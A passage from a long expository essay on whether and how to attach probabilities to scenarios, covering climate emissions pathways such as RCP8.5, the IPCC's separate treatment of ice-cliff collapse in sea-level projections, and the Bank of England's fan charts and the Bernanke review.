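Their more distinctive premise is that emissions depend on choices. How much coal people burn in 2070 will depend on future decisions about energy, technology and policy, which no physical law determines. An expert who puts odds on an emissions path is therefore giving an opinion about what other people will decide. Grübler and Nakicenovic concluded that such odds were no substitute for the missing frequencies. Knutti and colleagues (2008) similarly treated future emissions as a choice and reported the climate's response separately for each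 scenario.

Three years later, Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues restated the case in terms of deep uncertainty. They accepted probabilities for many physical quantities, such as climate sensitivity (the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide), but found them less convincing for the social and economic forces behind emissions, which influence one another and may change over time. The twentieth century differed in important ways from the nineteenth, so a distribution based on past trends could be a poor guide to the twenty-first.

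Their alternative was again robust decision making, which still uses probabilities, but to compare policies. An analyst might find that policy A does better than policy B under any distribution that puts more weight on climate sensitivities above 3.5°C than below. Suppose a port authority should build a higher sea wall if the chance of passing 3.5°C exceeds 20%. With the two invented paths, the wall is worth building whenever w is above about 27%. Readers still have to supply their own weights, as Schneider said they would, but they know which disagreements about w affect the decision. Lempert and colleagues admit that this approach is in many respects more subjective than the usual one, because analysts choose which models, input ranges and policies to test.

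### RCP8.5 and "business as usual"

The IPCC's fourth assessment, in 2007, used emissions from the SRES scenarios. For the fifth, researchers designed four new "representative concentration pathways", or RCPs (Rogelj, Meinshausen and Knutti, 2012, *Global warming under old and new scenarios using IPCC climate sensitivity range*). The number in each name is the extra energy trapped by the end of the century, in watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. RCP8.5 was the highest. Like the SRES scenarios, the RCPs were published without probabilities.

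RCP8.5 came from a scenario that assumed a large population, slow technological progress, heavy use of coal and no climate policy. It was near the top of the range of no-policy scenarios in the literature. It was also the only one of the four pathways built without climate policy, and energy modellers call any such scenario a "baseline". Many researchers and journalists then described RCP8.5 as "business as usual", which to most people means what will happen if nothing much changes. Climate modellers often used it because the effects of strong warming are easier to distinguish from natural variability. This extreme scenario became a common headline case although no one had published an argument that it was likely.

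The word "baseline" had caused problems earlier. When the U.S. Climate Change Science Program reviewed scenario methods, the social scientist Frans Berkhout commented that a no-policy baseline could be highly artificial for the European Union and some U.S. states, which were already introducing climate policies. The programme agreed that such a baseline might assume something very unlikely or even contrary to fact. It saw nothing incoherent in a baseline that keeps the policies already adopted and adds no new ones. "No policy" and "no new policy" can lead to very different emissions, and "business as usual" could mean either.

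In a January 2020 comment in *Nature*, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters urged people to stop treating RCP8.5 as the most likely outcome. They argued that it required an implausible increase in coal use, about fivefold by the end of the century, and that existing policies pointed to roughly 3°C of warming. They wanted scenario developers to attach likelihoods so that users could tell a worst case from an expected one. Schneider had made the same argument, predicting that users would otherwise supply their own weights. Users had since done so with RCP8.5, and in Hausfather and Peters's view the weight they gave it was far too high.

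One objection, made in a published reply, was that a single set of best-estimate probabilities for all future emissions scenarios could give decision-makers a false sense of certainty and lead to costly adjustments if the world took a different course. The objection is reasonable, but it applies mainly to publishing a single set. Suppose well-informed people put the probability of the high path in the invented example at anywhere from 5% to 20%. The chance of passing 3.5°C then ranges from about 8% to 16%. Publishing that range keeps the disagreement visible, and a reader who had assumed 54.5% can still see that no one in the group puts the chance that high.

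Researchers have since estimated the likelihoods in several ways. For *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely*, Ho, Budescu and Bosetti (2019) asked experts for subjective assessments. The later *Estimating the likelihood of GHG concentration scenarios* instead compares each pathway's implied emissions with five sets of probabilistic simulations from four models of the economy and climate. By this method, SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, is unlikely in the second half of the century.

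The newest scenario set, made for the CMIP7 round of climate-model experiments, goes further. Its designers judged emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5 to have become implausible, given cheaper renewable energy, the spread of climate policy and recent emissions trends, so they chose a lower path as their highest. Leaving out a path on these grounds is a judgement about likelihood. It resembles cutting a low-weight branch off a logic tree, which can lower the mean a good deal. The judgement covers only emissions, and the same warming could result from lower emissions if the climate is more sensitive than most scientists think, or if warming soils and forests release more carbon than expected.

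### Putting probabilities on seven scenarios

Working at the EDHEC Climate Institute, part of a French business school, Rebonato, Melin and Zhang (2025) made a more complete attempt in *How to Assign Probabilities to Climate Scenarios*. They had in mind investors, who need probabilities to calculate the expected income on which an asset's value depends.

They described each climate policy by how fast the world cuts emissions, and found that in their models higher carbon prices were closely associated with faster cuts. They could therefore use a probability distribution for the carbon price to derive one for policy. They started with 5,905 estimates of the best carbon price, which an earlier survey had collected from 207 economics papers. One estimate was about $110 million per tonne of carbon, which would imply a tax far greater than the world's income, so they reduced the weight of extreme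 values and discarded the most extreme. The remaining estimates averaged about $157 per tonne.

Governments charge emitters much less than economists recommend. Rebonato and colleagues therefore shifted the distribution downwards until its average matched an estimate of the price emitters actually pay, testing averages of $30, $50 and $70. They also built a second distribution without using the economists' recommendations. For this they used the maximum-entropy method, which finds the distribution that assumes the least beyond stated constraints. The constraints were an upper limit on the price and the same average. They simulated economic growth and the climate for each of 20 policy speeds, then combined the 20 results into a mixture.

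The two methods gave similar answers. The chance of keeping warming in 2100 to 1.5°C was never more than a few per cent. The executive summary gives a median of around 2.75°C and a 35–40% chance of exceeding 3°C, but the results section puts the median at 2.9–3.0°C, which would put the chance of exceeding 3°C close to half. Rebonato and colleagues take the agreement between the methods as a sign of robustness, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because they forced both distributions to have the same average price. If today's carbon prices are a poor guide to future policy, both methods are wrong in the same direction.

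They then applied the method to seven scenarios without probabilities from the forecasting firm Oxford Economics. They adjusted their own model to behave like the firm's, then looked for the weights on the seven scenarios that best reproduced the adjusted model's averages and covariances for economic output, emissions and temperature.

| Oxford Economics scenario | CO₂ emissions in 2050 (billion tonnes) | Warming by 2050 (°C) | Weight |
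|---|---|---|---|
| Climate Catastrophe | 53.5 | 2.28 | 57.5% |
| Climate Distress | 44.1 | 2.12 | 35.0% |
| Baseline | 32.8 | 1.94 | 5.0% |
| Low Demand | 10.9 | 1.64 | 0.1% |
| Net Zero | 1.1 | 1.65 | 1.0% |
| Net Zero Transformation | 0.3 | 1.64 | 1.0% |
| Delayed Transition | −0.3 | 1.72 | 0.4% |

The choice of weights makes a large difference to the estimates from these seven scenarios. Two of them pass 2°C by 2050, so weighting all seven equally gives a 29% chance of passing it, compared with 92.5% under the EDHEC weights. Equal weights also imply average emissions of about 20 billion tonnes in 2050, roughly half the 2025 level, while the EDHEC weights imply about 48 billion, an increase of nearly a quarter. A reader who relied only on the "Baseline" scenario would expect a modest fall in emissions and warming just below 2°C.

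The weights in the table, however, were chosen to make seven hand-picked paths match a separate distribution, much like the scenario weights that Adrian and colleagues declined to call probabilities. The 57.5% is therefore not the chance that the events in Climate Catastrophe will happen. Rebonato and colleagues explain that the set has three scenarios with slow cuts, four with very fast ones and nothing in between. If Oxford Economics had included an intermediate policy, some of the weight on the two worst scenarios would have moved to it. The overall distribution is less dramatic than the scenario names suggest, with a median for 2100 close to the roughly 3°C that Hausfather and Peters expected from existing policies.

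Some of the pessimism also comes from the method itself. With only an upper limit and an average to satisfy, the maximum-entropy distribution for the carbon price is exponential, so it is highest at zero and falls as the price rises. The method therefore makes a price of zero, and hence almost no effort to cut emissions, the most likely policy. A carbon price is also an incomplete measure of effort, since governments use subsidies and regulations too.

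### Who makes the choice?

Rebonato and colleagues put probabilities on the future choices of governments, which Grübler and Nakicenovic thought should not have any. Whether that is a mistake depends on who will use the figures.

A single world government that could choose between the two invented paths would need the separate figures, 60% and 5%, like the government in the World3 dispute. An average would include a guess at the government's own decision. For this reader, the human-choice argument is right, and the scenarios belong in separate columns.

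The port authority, by contrast, has no say over world emissions, and the ships, storms and sea level it has to plan for will be the same whether physics or politics caused them. It needs one overall probability, or at least a range. Estimating w is hard because it depends on other people's choices, but people routinely forecast such choices, as lenders do with loan repayment and investors do with elections.

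Most governments are more like the port than like the imaginary world government. Suppose a country produces 1% of global emissions, and its climate policy can move w only from 30% to 29%. That would lower the chance of passing 3.5°C from 21.5% to about 21%. The country should still compare policies by their effects, but its plans for flood defences depend almost entirely on what other countries do, and it has no reason to avoid estimating that. Only negotiators acting together come close to choosing the global emissions path, and even they cannot bind their successors for 80 years.

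So the argument is only against giving people probabilities for their own decisions in place of the consequences of each option. Everyone else can still be given those probabilities. The argument is also a weak defence of SRES, whose terms of reference had already excluded climate policy. Probabilities for those scenarios would have described population, growth and technology in a world without climate policy, and a negotiator could have used them without being told the odds of the negotiation succeeding. The argument is stronger against weighting the RCPs. Some of those pathways require strong climate policy and others don't, so any weights would have to include a forecast of what governments decide.

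Webster and colleagues showed how to separate uncertainty about policy from other uncertainty. They estimated one probability distribution for the climate with no policy and another with a cap on emissions, treating the policy as a decision made once and for all. Each distribution includes uncertainty about economic growth, technology and the climate's response, but they assigned no probability to the policy decision. A negotiator can compare the two distributions directly, and a port authority can combine them into a mixture using its own w.

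A more difficult objection is that publishing a probability can change it. Berkhout raised this too, arguing that people's reactions to forecasts, together with innovation and the complexity of social causes, can make it hard to justify assigning probabilities to social and economic scenarios. The U.S. Climate Change Science Program agreed that these problems made the task harder, but not that they made every attempt inappropriate.

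In principle, a forecaster can allow for the reaction. Suppose that alarmed governments would respond to a published w by cutting emissions, making the true chance of the high path 60% minus 0.4 times the published figure. Publishing 60% would reduce the true figure to 36%, so the forecast would be wrong because people believed it. Publishing 43% would leave the true figure at about 43%. But nobody knows the real value of that 0.4, and a forecaster who guesses it adds another uncertain judgement about human behaviour to the first. Rebonato and colleagues made no such adjustment. They hope that their estimates will prove self-refuting by prompting governments to act, but they see little encouragement in recent international politics.

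## Sea-level rise: ice-sheet collapse reported outside the main range

The largest uncertainty in long-range sea-level forecasts is how fast the ice sheets will shrink as the world warms. How ice breaks depends on physics, so the argument against assigning probabilities to human choices doesn't apply. Even so, in its Sixth Assessment Report of 2021, the IPCC left a disputed collapse mechanism out of its main range and published a separate, wider range instead of weighting the rival ice models.

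### How an ice cliff might collapse

Much of the West Antarctic Ice Sheet rests on bedrock hundreds to thousands of metres below sea level. At the coast, the ice extends over the sea as floating shelves, which hold back the glaciers behind them. Warm sea water thins the shelves from below. In a hotter climate, meltwater could also drain into crevasses from above and split the shelves apart.

According to the *marine ice-cliff instability* hypothesis, the glacier would end in a bare cliff without its shelf, and a tall enough cliff would break under its own weight. If the bed slopes downwards inland, the ice behind would form a taller cliff, which would break in turn, and the retreat could continue deep into the ice sheet. An older idea, marine ice-sheet instability, holds that a glacier retreating down such a slope loses ice faster because it exposes thicker ice to the ocean, even if no cliffs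 break.

The cliff hypothesis became prominent when DeConto and Pollard (2016), in *Contribution of Antarctica to Past and Future Sea-Level Rise*, added it to an ice-sheet model to explain sea levels in past warm periods. Between about 130,000 and 115,000 years ago, global temperatures were at most 2°C or so higher than today's, but the sea was 6 to 9.3 metres higher. DeConto and Pollard estimated that 3.6 to 7.4 metres of this must have come from Antarctica, more than the models used for projections could easily produce. Their model could produce that much once it included collapsing shelves and cliffs. With unabated emissions, it projected more than a metre of sea-level rise from Antarctica by 2100 and more than 15 metres by 2500.

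Most other models projected far less rise. *Evolving understanding of Antarctic ice-sheet physics and ambiguity in probabilistic sea-level projections* (2017) cites one with a 95th percentile of 30 centimetres for the century and another that projected 39 centimetres under high emissions.

### Evidence since 2016

McSweeney (2019), in *Studies shed new light on Antarctica's future contribution to sea level rise*, reported that a February 2019 re-analysis in *Nature* concluded the 2016 figure was probably too high. The researchers could reproduce the ancient sea levels, and the ice losses of 1992 to 2017, without any cliff collapse. When they left it out, the 95th percentile of Antarctica's contribution this century stayed below 43 centimetres. This removed the main argument for cliff collapse. But if models fit the past equally well with and without it, past records give a forecaster no reason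 to favour either version.

Research on how ice breaks has cast more doubt on the ice-cliff hypothesis. Ice is brittle under a sudden load but flows under a slow one. According to *Marine ice cliff instability mitigated by slow removal of ice shelves* (2019), a 90-metre cliff would fail only if its ice shelf disappeared in under an hour. If the shelf took more than a few days to disappear, a cliff would have to be about 540 metres high to fail. Jeremy Bassis and colleagues at the University of Michigan modelled breaking and flowing together, and found that a cliff can stabilise if the ice stretches and thins quickly enough. Otherwise, rapid collapse remains possible.

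Until recently, every projection that included the mechanism came from a single model with a simple rule for when cliffs break. A 2024 study used a rule based more closely on physics in three ice-sheet models of Thwaites Glacier, one of the largest in West Antarctica. The researchers removed all the floating ice, and the glacier did not retreat further this century in any of the models. They then forced it back into its deeper basin to expose a taller cliff, which also stabilised as the ice thinned.

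A Scientific American essay on the study warns that the result doesn't mean Thwaites is stable. The glacier's yearly ice loss has grown more than fivefold since the 1990s, and its bed slopes downward inland. ScienceNews.dk's *One Antarctic glacier could soon lose mass* reports newer modelling in which Thwaites alone could soon lose ice at the rate of the entire continent, though models disagree widely about this glacier. The probability of runaway cliff collapse before 2100 should still be lower now than in 2016. The evidence is much less informative about 2300, by which time far more of the shelves could have gone.

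### Two ranges in one report

The IPCC had already tried several ways of handling rapid ice loss, which Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2023) trace in *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users*. The first three assessments left rapid ice loss out of their projection tables because their authors thought a large Antarctic contribution within a century unlikely. In 2007 the IPCC withdrew that judgement and said it could not assess the likelihood. It estimated that faster ice discharge might add up to 0.17 metres, but left this out of its totals. The 2013 report gave "likely" ranges again, with a caveat that the collapse of parts of Antarctica could add several tenths of a metre.

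In *Ocean, Cryosphere and Sea Level Change* (2021), Fox-Kemper, Hewitt and colleagues used the IPCC's confidence scale to decide which processes belonged in the main range. Confidence describes the quality and consistency of the evidence and how far experts agree. Likelihood is a separate measure of probability, and "likely" means at least 66%. The main range includes only processes that they could project with at least medium confidence. They left out ice-cliff instability because they had low confidence in anyone's ability to quantify it.

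The table gives their figures for the highest emissions path, SSP5-8.5, in metres above the 1995–2014 average. The ranges run from the 17th to the 83rd percentile.

| Treatment of the ice sheets | 2100, median | 2100, range | 2150, median | 2150, range | 2300, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard models | 0.77 | 0.63–1.01 | 1.32 | 0.98–1.88 | 1.7–6.8 |
| Model with ice-cliff instability | 0.99 | 0.82–1.19 | 3.48 | 2.57–4.82 | 9.5–16.2 |
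| Structured expert judgement | 1.00 | 0.70–1.60 | 1.79 | 1.22–2.94 | 2.4–6.3 |
| All of these together | 0.88 | 0.63–1.60 | 1.98 | 0.98–4.82 | 1.7–16 |

For 2100, the official likely range is 0.63 to 1.01 metres, and the low-confidence range reported beside it is 0.63 to 1.60 metres. For 2300, all methods are rated low-confidence. The projections are 1.7 to 6.8 metres without ice-cliff instability and up to 16 metres with it.

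The 1.60-metre figure for 2100 comes from the experts' estimates; the cliff model's 83rd percentile is 1.19 metres. Antarctica's median contribution in the cliff model is 0.34 metres by 2100, about a third of the 2016 figure, because the IPCC used newer projections that DeConto and colleagues published in 2021. By 2150 the cliff model sets the top of the range, and by 2300 its results no longer overlap with any of the others. Under low emissions, its median sea-level rise for 2100 is 0.41 metres, close to the standard models' 0.44.

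The main range is therefore a conditional forecast, which assumes that the poorly understood processes contribute nothing more to sea-level rise. Fox-Kemper and colleagues declined to publish a "very likely" range, which would cover at least 90% of the probability, because the omitted processes could add so much at the upper end.

A rule based on confidence would leave a mechanism out of the range if the evidence for it were thin, whether experts gave it an even chance or a 1% chance. Readers therefore can't infer from the omission that the IPCC thought collapse improbable. This mistake is easy to make because the summary for policymakers shows the high case as a dashed curve labelled a "low-likelihood, high-impact storyline". Kopp and colleagues explain that the IPCC uses this label for outcomes whose probability is low *or not well known*, and that "not well known" is the part that matters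 for the ice sheets. A policymaker who reads only the label will take it to mean that the outcome is improbable. In the caption to a later version of the chart, the IPCC does state that the curve, drawn at the 83rd percentile of the low-confidence projections, is not part of a likely range.

### Probability boxes

The bottom row of the table combines the methods without weights, in a *probability box* (p-box) rather than a mixture. To build a p-box, an analyst draws each method's cumulative distribution, which shows the probability of a rise at or below each level. The box is the area between the outermost curves. Its 17th percentile is a range, from the lowest 17th percentile of any method to the highest, and the same is true of every other percentile.

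The published range runs from the lowest 17th percentile to the highest 83rd percentile of the three distributions. For 2100, the 17th percentiles are 0.63, 0.82 and 0.70 metres and the 83rd percentiles are 1.01, 1.19 and 1.60 metres, so the range is 0.63 to 1.60 metres. Whichever distribution is right, there is at least a 66% chance that the true value lies in that range.

Kopp and colleagues treat the width of the p-box as a measure of *ambiguity*, the economist Daniel Ellsberg's term for uncertainty that no single probability distribution can represent. Each curve shows how uncertain the outcome is under one method, and the distance between the curves shows how much the methods disagree. Whatever weights a reader gives the three methods, the combined curve lies inside the box, so the box can be reported without choosing weights.

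The box has a serious drawback, however, because the most extreme method, unweighted, sets its edge. In 2150 the upper end is 4.82 metres, which comes entirely from the cliff model. If a planner gave that model a 10% weight and the standard models 90%, smooth curves fitted to the published percentiles would put the mixture's 83rd percentile at about 2.2 metres, and the median would rise only from 1.32 to about 1.39 metres. A second extreme model, however implausible, could push the edge of the box out further, whereas in a mixture a small weight would limit its effect. Because the IPCC avoided choosing a weight for the disputed model, that model had far more influence on the top of the wider range than most weights would have given it.

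### Putting collapse into one distribution

In *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019) asked 22 ice-sheet experts for probability distributions of how much Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica would add to sea level under low and high warming. The experts could allow for any process they thought relevant, including cliff collapse, so the paper weighted these possibilities into its estimates instead of reporting them separately.

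The seismic studies normally gave each evaluator's tree equal weight. Bamber and colleagues instead weighted experts by how well they did on a test, using a method developed by their co-author Roger Cooke. In the test, each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for questions about their own field whose answers the analysts already know. For a well-calibrated expert, about 18 of 20 true answers should fall between the 5th and 95th percentiles, and about half of the 20 should be above the medians. An expert whose ranges contain only 10 of the 20 is badly overconfident and gets little or no weight. The method also rewards narrow ranges, since anyone could include every answer by making the ranges very wide.

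This directly addresses the overconfidence that Morgan found among experts. But it can't show that someone who estimates recent ice losses well will also judge an unprecedented collapse well, because there are no test questions about such a collapse.

Under high warming, the experts' combined distribution has a long upper tail. When Bamber and colleagues added thermal expansion and glaciers, the 95th percentile for total sea-level rise by 2100 exceeded 2 metres, and they recommended that planners use scenarios above that level. By 2200, the 95th percentile for the ice sheets alone is 7.5 metres. Part of the tail comes from dependence between the ice sheets. If the conditions that melt Greenland quickly also destabilise West Antarctica, very large losses from both are more likely to occur together. Accounting for this dependence raised the estimates by roughly 15%.

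One distribution is easier to use than a box because a port authority can read off the chance of passing any level and work out an expected loss. But it can't tell how much of the tail comes from ice cliffs. GlobalMass' *Plain language summary* of the study lists ice-cliff instability among the poorly understood processes behind the high figures for 2200, without giving its share. The experts also probably answered before the *Nature* re-analysis appeared, since the study came out only three months after it, and readers can't adjust the result for that.

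Fox-Kemper and colleagues rated the expert projections as low confidence for a similar reason. Individual experts might have included processes that nobody can yet quantify well, and no one had examined their reasoning in detail. But it would be wrong to dismiss the whole tail as an effect of the cliff hypothesis, which concerns Antarctica, because the experts' high-end estimates exceed those of the standard models by more for Greenland. In the IPCC's version of the figures for 2100, the experts' 83rd percentile is higher by 0.41 metres for Greenland and by 0.22 metres for Antarctica.

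### What planners did with the separate case

California had used a separate high-end scenario before the IPCC drew its dashed curve. The state's 2017 science assessment listed a median, a likely range and the 95th and 99.5th percentiles, along with an extreme scenario, called H++, that was not assigned a probability. H++ was based on the U.S. government's estimate of 2.5 metres as the maximum plausible global rise by 2100.

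The state's 2018 planning guidance used these columns to set a standard, recommending the 83rd percentile for projects with low risk aversion and H++ for those with extremely high risk aversion. Under a rule like this, the builders of a coastal footpath could use the 83rd percentile and the owners of a power station could use H++, and neither would need a probability for ice-sheet collapse. But the state had to decide which kinds of project should plan for an outcome of unknown probability.

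In 2022 a U.S. interagency task force used the IPCC's later figures to lower its highest sea-level scenario for 2100 from 2.5 metres to 2.0. Separate reporting therefore doesn't protect a planning standard from changes in the science, because a standard based on the highest scenario relies on the part of the forecast most likely to change.

In 2019, New Jersey's advisers instead combined conventional projections and expert judgement in p-boxes, but reported the results as plain statements such as "less than a 17% chance" of exceeding a given level. Under the state's guidance, planners could then choose a level according to their tolerance for risk.

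Kopp and colleagues, several of whom worked on the IPCC chapter, want assessments to present projections at different levels of confidence in the same main tables and figures, because planners often copy these and lose the caveats. They also recommend showing when the sea will pass a given height. On the highest emissions path, the medium-confidence processes would probably raise the sea by more than 1 metre between about 2100 and 2150. With the low-confidence processes, that could happen by about 2080. An engineer can compare those dates with the planned life of a sea wall. Kopp and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet established whether this approach leads to better decisions.

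### Does leaving collapse out make the range look too safe?

Critics of the 2007 report objected that leaving out some ice processes but not others would confuse people about what the range covered. The way people used the 2013 report supports them. Kopp and colleagues looked at five regional assessments that relied on its figures without an IPCC author to explain them. Four treated the likely range as having a 90% probability, when the IPCC meant about 66%. Four of the five tried to allow for extra ice loss from Antarctica, but only one did so because of the IPCC's caveat.

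If the authors privately gave the cliff model a 20% chance of being right, a planner who relied on the main range would be slightly too optimistic about 2100 and far too optimistic about 2150. The chance of passing 1.01 metres by 2100 is about 17% on the standard models and a little under half on the cliff model, so the overall chance would be about 23%. For 2150, the standard models give about a 17% chance of passing 1.88 metres and the cliff model gives at least 83%, so the overall chance would be at least 30%.

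The argument against including the mechanism is that the published range would then depend on one contested model. In 2016, that model projected an Antarctic contribution of one metre by 2100. Combining that projection, at the same 20% weight, with a standard figure of 0.12 metres would have given a mean contribution of about 0.30 metres. With the 2021 projections, the mean would have dropped to about 0.16 metres, so a revision to the model that the authors trusted least would have nearly halved the headline figure.

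This reply is much stronger for 2300 than for 2100. The midpoints of the 2300 ranges with and without cliff collapse are more than 8 metres apart, so two scientists who gave collapse probabilities of 5% and 25% would publish means about 1.7 metres apart. Each mean would mostly reflect the scientist's choice of w. For 2100, the expert study shows that forecasters can produce a single distribution with a fat tail without relying on the cliff model alone, and the IPCC could reasonably have included one in its summary alongside the likely range.

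The chapter prints each method's results, so a planner with an opinion about cliff collapse can calculate a mixture. But there was only enough research to produce low-confidence projections for two emissions paths, one low and one very high. Current policies point to emissions between the two, and nobody has good evidence about how much warming in that range would set off a collapse.

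## Central banks: from probability fans to alternative scenarios

Central banks set interest rates based on where they expect the economy to be in two or three years, because rate changes take time to affect prices. Their forecasts cover much shorter periods than those for emissions or sea level, so anyone can soon compare them with what happened. For about thirty years, the Bank of England weighted the risks to inflation into one published probability distribution. In 2024, an outside reviewer advised it to publish alternative scenarios instead.

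### How the Bank built a fan chart

Every quarter, the nine members of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee agree a forecast of inflation, growth and unemployment for the next three years. *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024) describes how they and the Bank's staff turned each forecast into a *fan chart*, a line that spreads into coloured bands as it extends into the future.

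They started with the mode, the single most likely path. The narrow band around it had a 30% chance of containing the outcome, and the whole fan had a 90% chance. The fan's width was based on the size of the Bank's forecast errors since 2004, with less weight on those from 2020, the first year of the pandemic. Members could widen or narrow the fan if they thought the future was more or less uncertain than the past, but they rarely did. More often they adjusted the skew by moving probability from one side of the mode to the other.

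The Bank's curve joins halves of two bell curves at the mode m. The lower half has a standard deviation of σ₁ and the upper half one of σ₂. If they differ, the mean moves away from the mode:

mean − m = √(2/π) × (σ₂ − σ₁) ≈ 0.8 × (σ₂ − σ₁)

Suppose the most likely inflation rate in two years is 2%, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point on both sides. The 90% band then runs from about 0.4% to 3.6%. Now suppose the committee sees a 20% chance of an energy shock that would add 3 points to inflation. On average the shock adds 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 points, so the mean should be 2.6%. The committee can get that mean by leaving the mode at 2% and raising σ₂, the standard deviation above the mode, to 1.75 points.

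The new fan describes the probabilities fairly well. It gives inflation a 16% chance of exceeding 4%, compared with 19% for a mixture of the two scenarios. But it doesn't show that the risk comes from an energy shock. A 30% chance that wages and prices would push each other up, adding 2 points to inflation, would also raise the mean by 0.6 points and produce the same fan. A central bank might not respond to a one-off jump in energy prices, but it would normally raise interest rates to counter a wage-price spiral, so an investor trying to guess the Bank's next move needs to know which of the two the committee has in mind.

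Opposite risks are even harder to see. If the committee expects a 20% chance of a slump that would lower inflation by 3 points, in addition to the energy shock, the two effects average to zero and the fan is symmetrical again, with no skew. Unless the committee also widens the fan, which it seldom did, the chart will show a 10% chance that inflation falls outside the 90% band, when the committee's own beliefs imply about 42%.

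### What Bernanke found

Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the U.S. Federal Reserve, began his review of the Bank of England's forecasting in 2023, after inflation had risen far above the Bank's forecasts. He and his team held about 60 interviews and compared the Bank with six other central banks. The Bank's forecasts had become much worse since the pandemic, but so had everyone else's, and its record was generally in the middle of the group. He mainly criticized how the Bank made and used its forecasts.

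He thought the fan charts were "uncomfortably ad hoc". Past errors were a defensible starting point for the width, but as far as he could tell, the committee's adjustments to width and skew had little or no basis in data. The committee also did not adjust the charts for different variables together, although a risk that raises inflation will usually affect growth and unemployment too. Doing this properly would take hundreds of simulations. Most of the journalists and investors he interviewed also saw little value in the charts, and the press rarely printed them.

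Bernanke recommended dropping the fan charts and also the published means, because the Bank calculated each mean from the width and skew of its fan. He wanted to replace them with a regular discussion of uncertainty that would include the Bank's record of past errors and describe in words which risks were larger.

His more serious complaint was that most people read the central forecast as unconditional, when it was conditional. The Bank assumed that interest rates would follow the path implied by financial markets and that the government would do only what it had already announced, whether or not the committee believed either. In February 2021 the Bank projected high unemployment because it had to assume that the government's furlough scheme, which was paying the wages of idle workers, would end, although hardly anyone expected it to. In November 2022 it projected a long recession, largely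 because the markets expected higher interest rates than the committee probably did.

Bernanke points out that the Bank also mixed two kinds of estimate. It forecast the mode, but used market prices that reflect the mean of investors' expectations for interest rates, once any risk premium is removed. He mentions in a footnote that the Bank could instead build the whole forecast from means, which he calls a radical step.

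### What the scenarios were for

Bernanke wanted the committee to choose a few scenarios early in each forecasting round and to publish those that best explained its decision. A reasonable first set might include one scenario with a different path for interest rates, one or two in which a particular risk came about, and sometimes one in which a key assumption about the economy was wrong. The set could change every quarter.

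In the invented example, the energy shock would have its own line on the chart, reaching 5% inflation. The Bank could show how it expected to change interest rates in response, which would help outsiders predict its behaviour. It could also use scenarios to examine past mistakes, by rerunning an old forecast with the actual energy prices and seeing how much of the error remained.

His twelve recommendations don't include assigning probabilities to the scenarios. He does say that if a risk leads committee members to change interest rates, they should be clear about its costs and how likely they think it is, but he thinks words are enough for this.

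His proposals had precedents at other central banks. In 2024 most of the six others published no fan charts. The European Central Bank did, but its charts were symmetrical and based only on past forecast errors, so they did not show which risks were larger. Practice on scenarios varied more. The Federal Reserve and the Bank of Canada rarely or never published them, while the Swedish and Norwegian central banks published a few, including how interest rates would respond.

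### The case for keeping the probabilities

Aikman and Barwell's *The Bernanke Review* collects 28 essays on the recommendations, many by former Bank economists and committee members. Most contributors liked the idea of scenarios, but several objected to losing the numbers.

Richard Barwell, an economist at BNP Paribas Asset Management, argues that interest rates should depend on the probability-weighted average of all possible outcomes, and that nobody can work out that average from scenarios. In the energy example, a committee that wants mean inflation of 2% should aim for a mode of 1.4%. If it says only that risks are "to the upside", readers can work out that it is aiming below 2%, but not whether it is aiming for 1.9% or 1.4%.

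Bernanke's answer, in effect, is that the Bank never really knew the 0.6 either. Barwell accepts that the mean is extremely hard to estimate, but he would have had the Bank put more effort into it, because having to produce the number makes the committee think about what matters. Barwell has the stronger argument, because the committee can't avoid having a view of the average when it sets a rate, and removing the figure only makes that view harder to inspect. A poorly founded skew is a good reason to improve the estimate or to publish it with a warning.

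Charles Goodhart of the London School of Economics, who sat on the committee in its first years, used Bernanke's own phrase against him, arguing that choosing two or three of the huge number of possible scenarios is surely more ad hoc than drawing a fan chart. He added that some of the most important scenarios are political, and doubted that the Bank could publish a forecast for each possible winner of an American presidential election, or one in which investors lost confidence in the British government's debt.

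David Aikman of King's Business School raised the problem of accountability. Fan charts can be checked against events. Out of 40 forecasts, about 12 outcomes should fall inside the 30% band and about 36 inside the 90% band, and if only 25 fall inside the wider band, the fans were too narrow. Scenarios without probabilities can't be tested this way. If the energy shock never happens, the energy scenario was neither right nor wrong. This is a strong objection for a central bank, which makes four forecasts a year and sees the results within three years. It is much weaker against the IPCC's separate treatment of ice-sheet collapse, because nobody alive today will see 40 independent outcomes of sea-level forecasts that run to 2100.

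Citi's Ben Nabarro worried that, with several scenarios, two committee members who disagree about how the Bank should respond to inflation could each emphasise a different one and never debate the issue. With a fan chart, members at least had to agree on its width and skew.

The reforms also had supporters, who wrote at the same time as the critics and didn't answer them directly. Jack Meaning of Barclays thought a few written sentences would convey the fan charts' content more accurately and honestly. Kate Barker, a committee member from 2001 to 2010, agreed that the charts in their existing form had probably outlived their usefulness. She liked the way scenarios separate different kinds of uncertainty, which the fans "tend to mash" together. She also recalled that in her years on the committee it never seemed appropriate to say that uncertainty had fallen, which suggests that the width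 of the fans was not a very good measure of what members believed. But she thought a fan was still the better way to show uncertainty about how a known shock would feed through the economy.

Jens Larsen of the consultancy Eurasia Group welcomed scenarios because, like Lempert and colleagues, he prefers policies that hold up under several of them. He also gave an example of a published probability that does harm. The Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's fiscal forecaster, uses a central forecast and a fan to judge whether the government has a better than 50% chance of meeting its borrowing rules five years later. That judgement determines how much the government can spend, so a small revision to a very uncertain forecast can change the budget. The rule is mainly at fault, but a government can only write such a rule if somebody publishes the probability.

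Two contributors also disagreed about how readers would respond to scenarios, though neither offered evidence. Goodhart expected the public to ignore them and look only at the central line, as they had with the fans. DeAnne Julius, another early committee member, expected journalists to prefer the more eye-catching scenarios to the central forecast.

### Scenarios with weights

Shamik Dhar, chief economist at BNY Mellon Investment Management, was already doing what neither the Bank nor Bernanke proposed. His team writes a few distinct stories about the economy and gives each a bell curve and a probability. They combine these into a mixture and publish the result as fan charts. The spread of the mixture has two sources:

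variance of the mixture = average variance within the scenarios + variance of the scenarios' means

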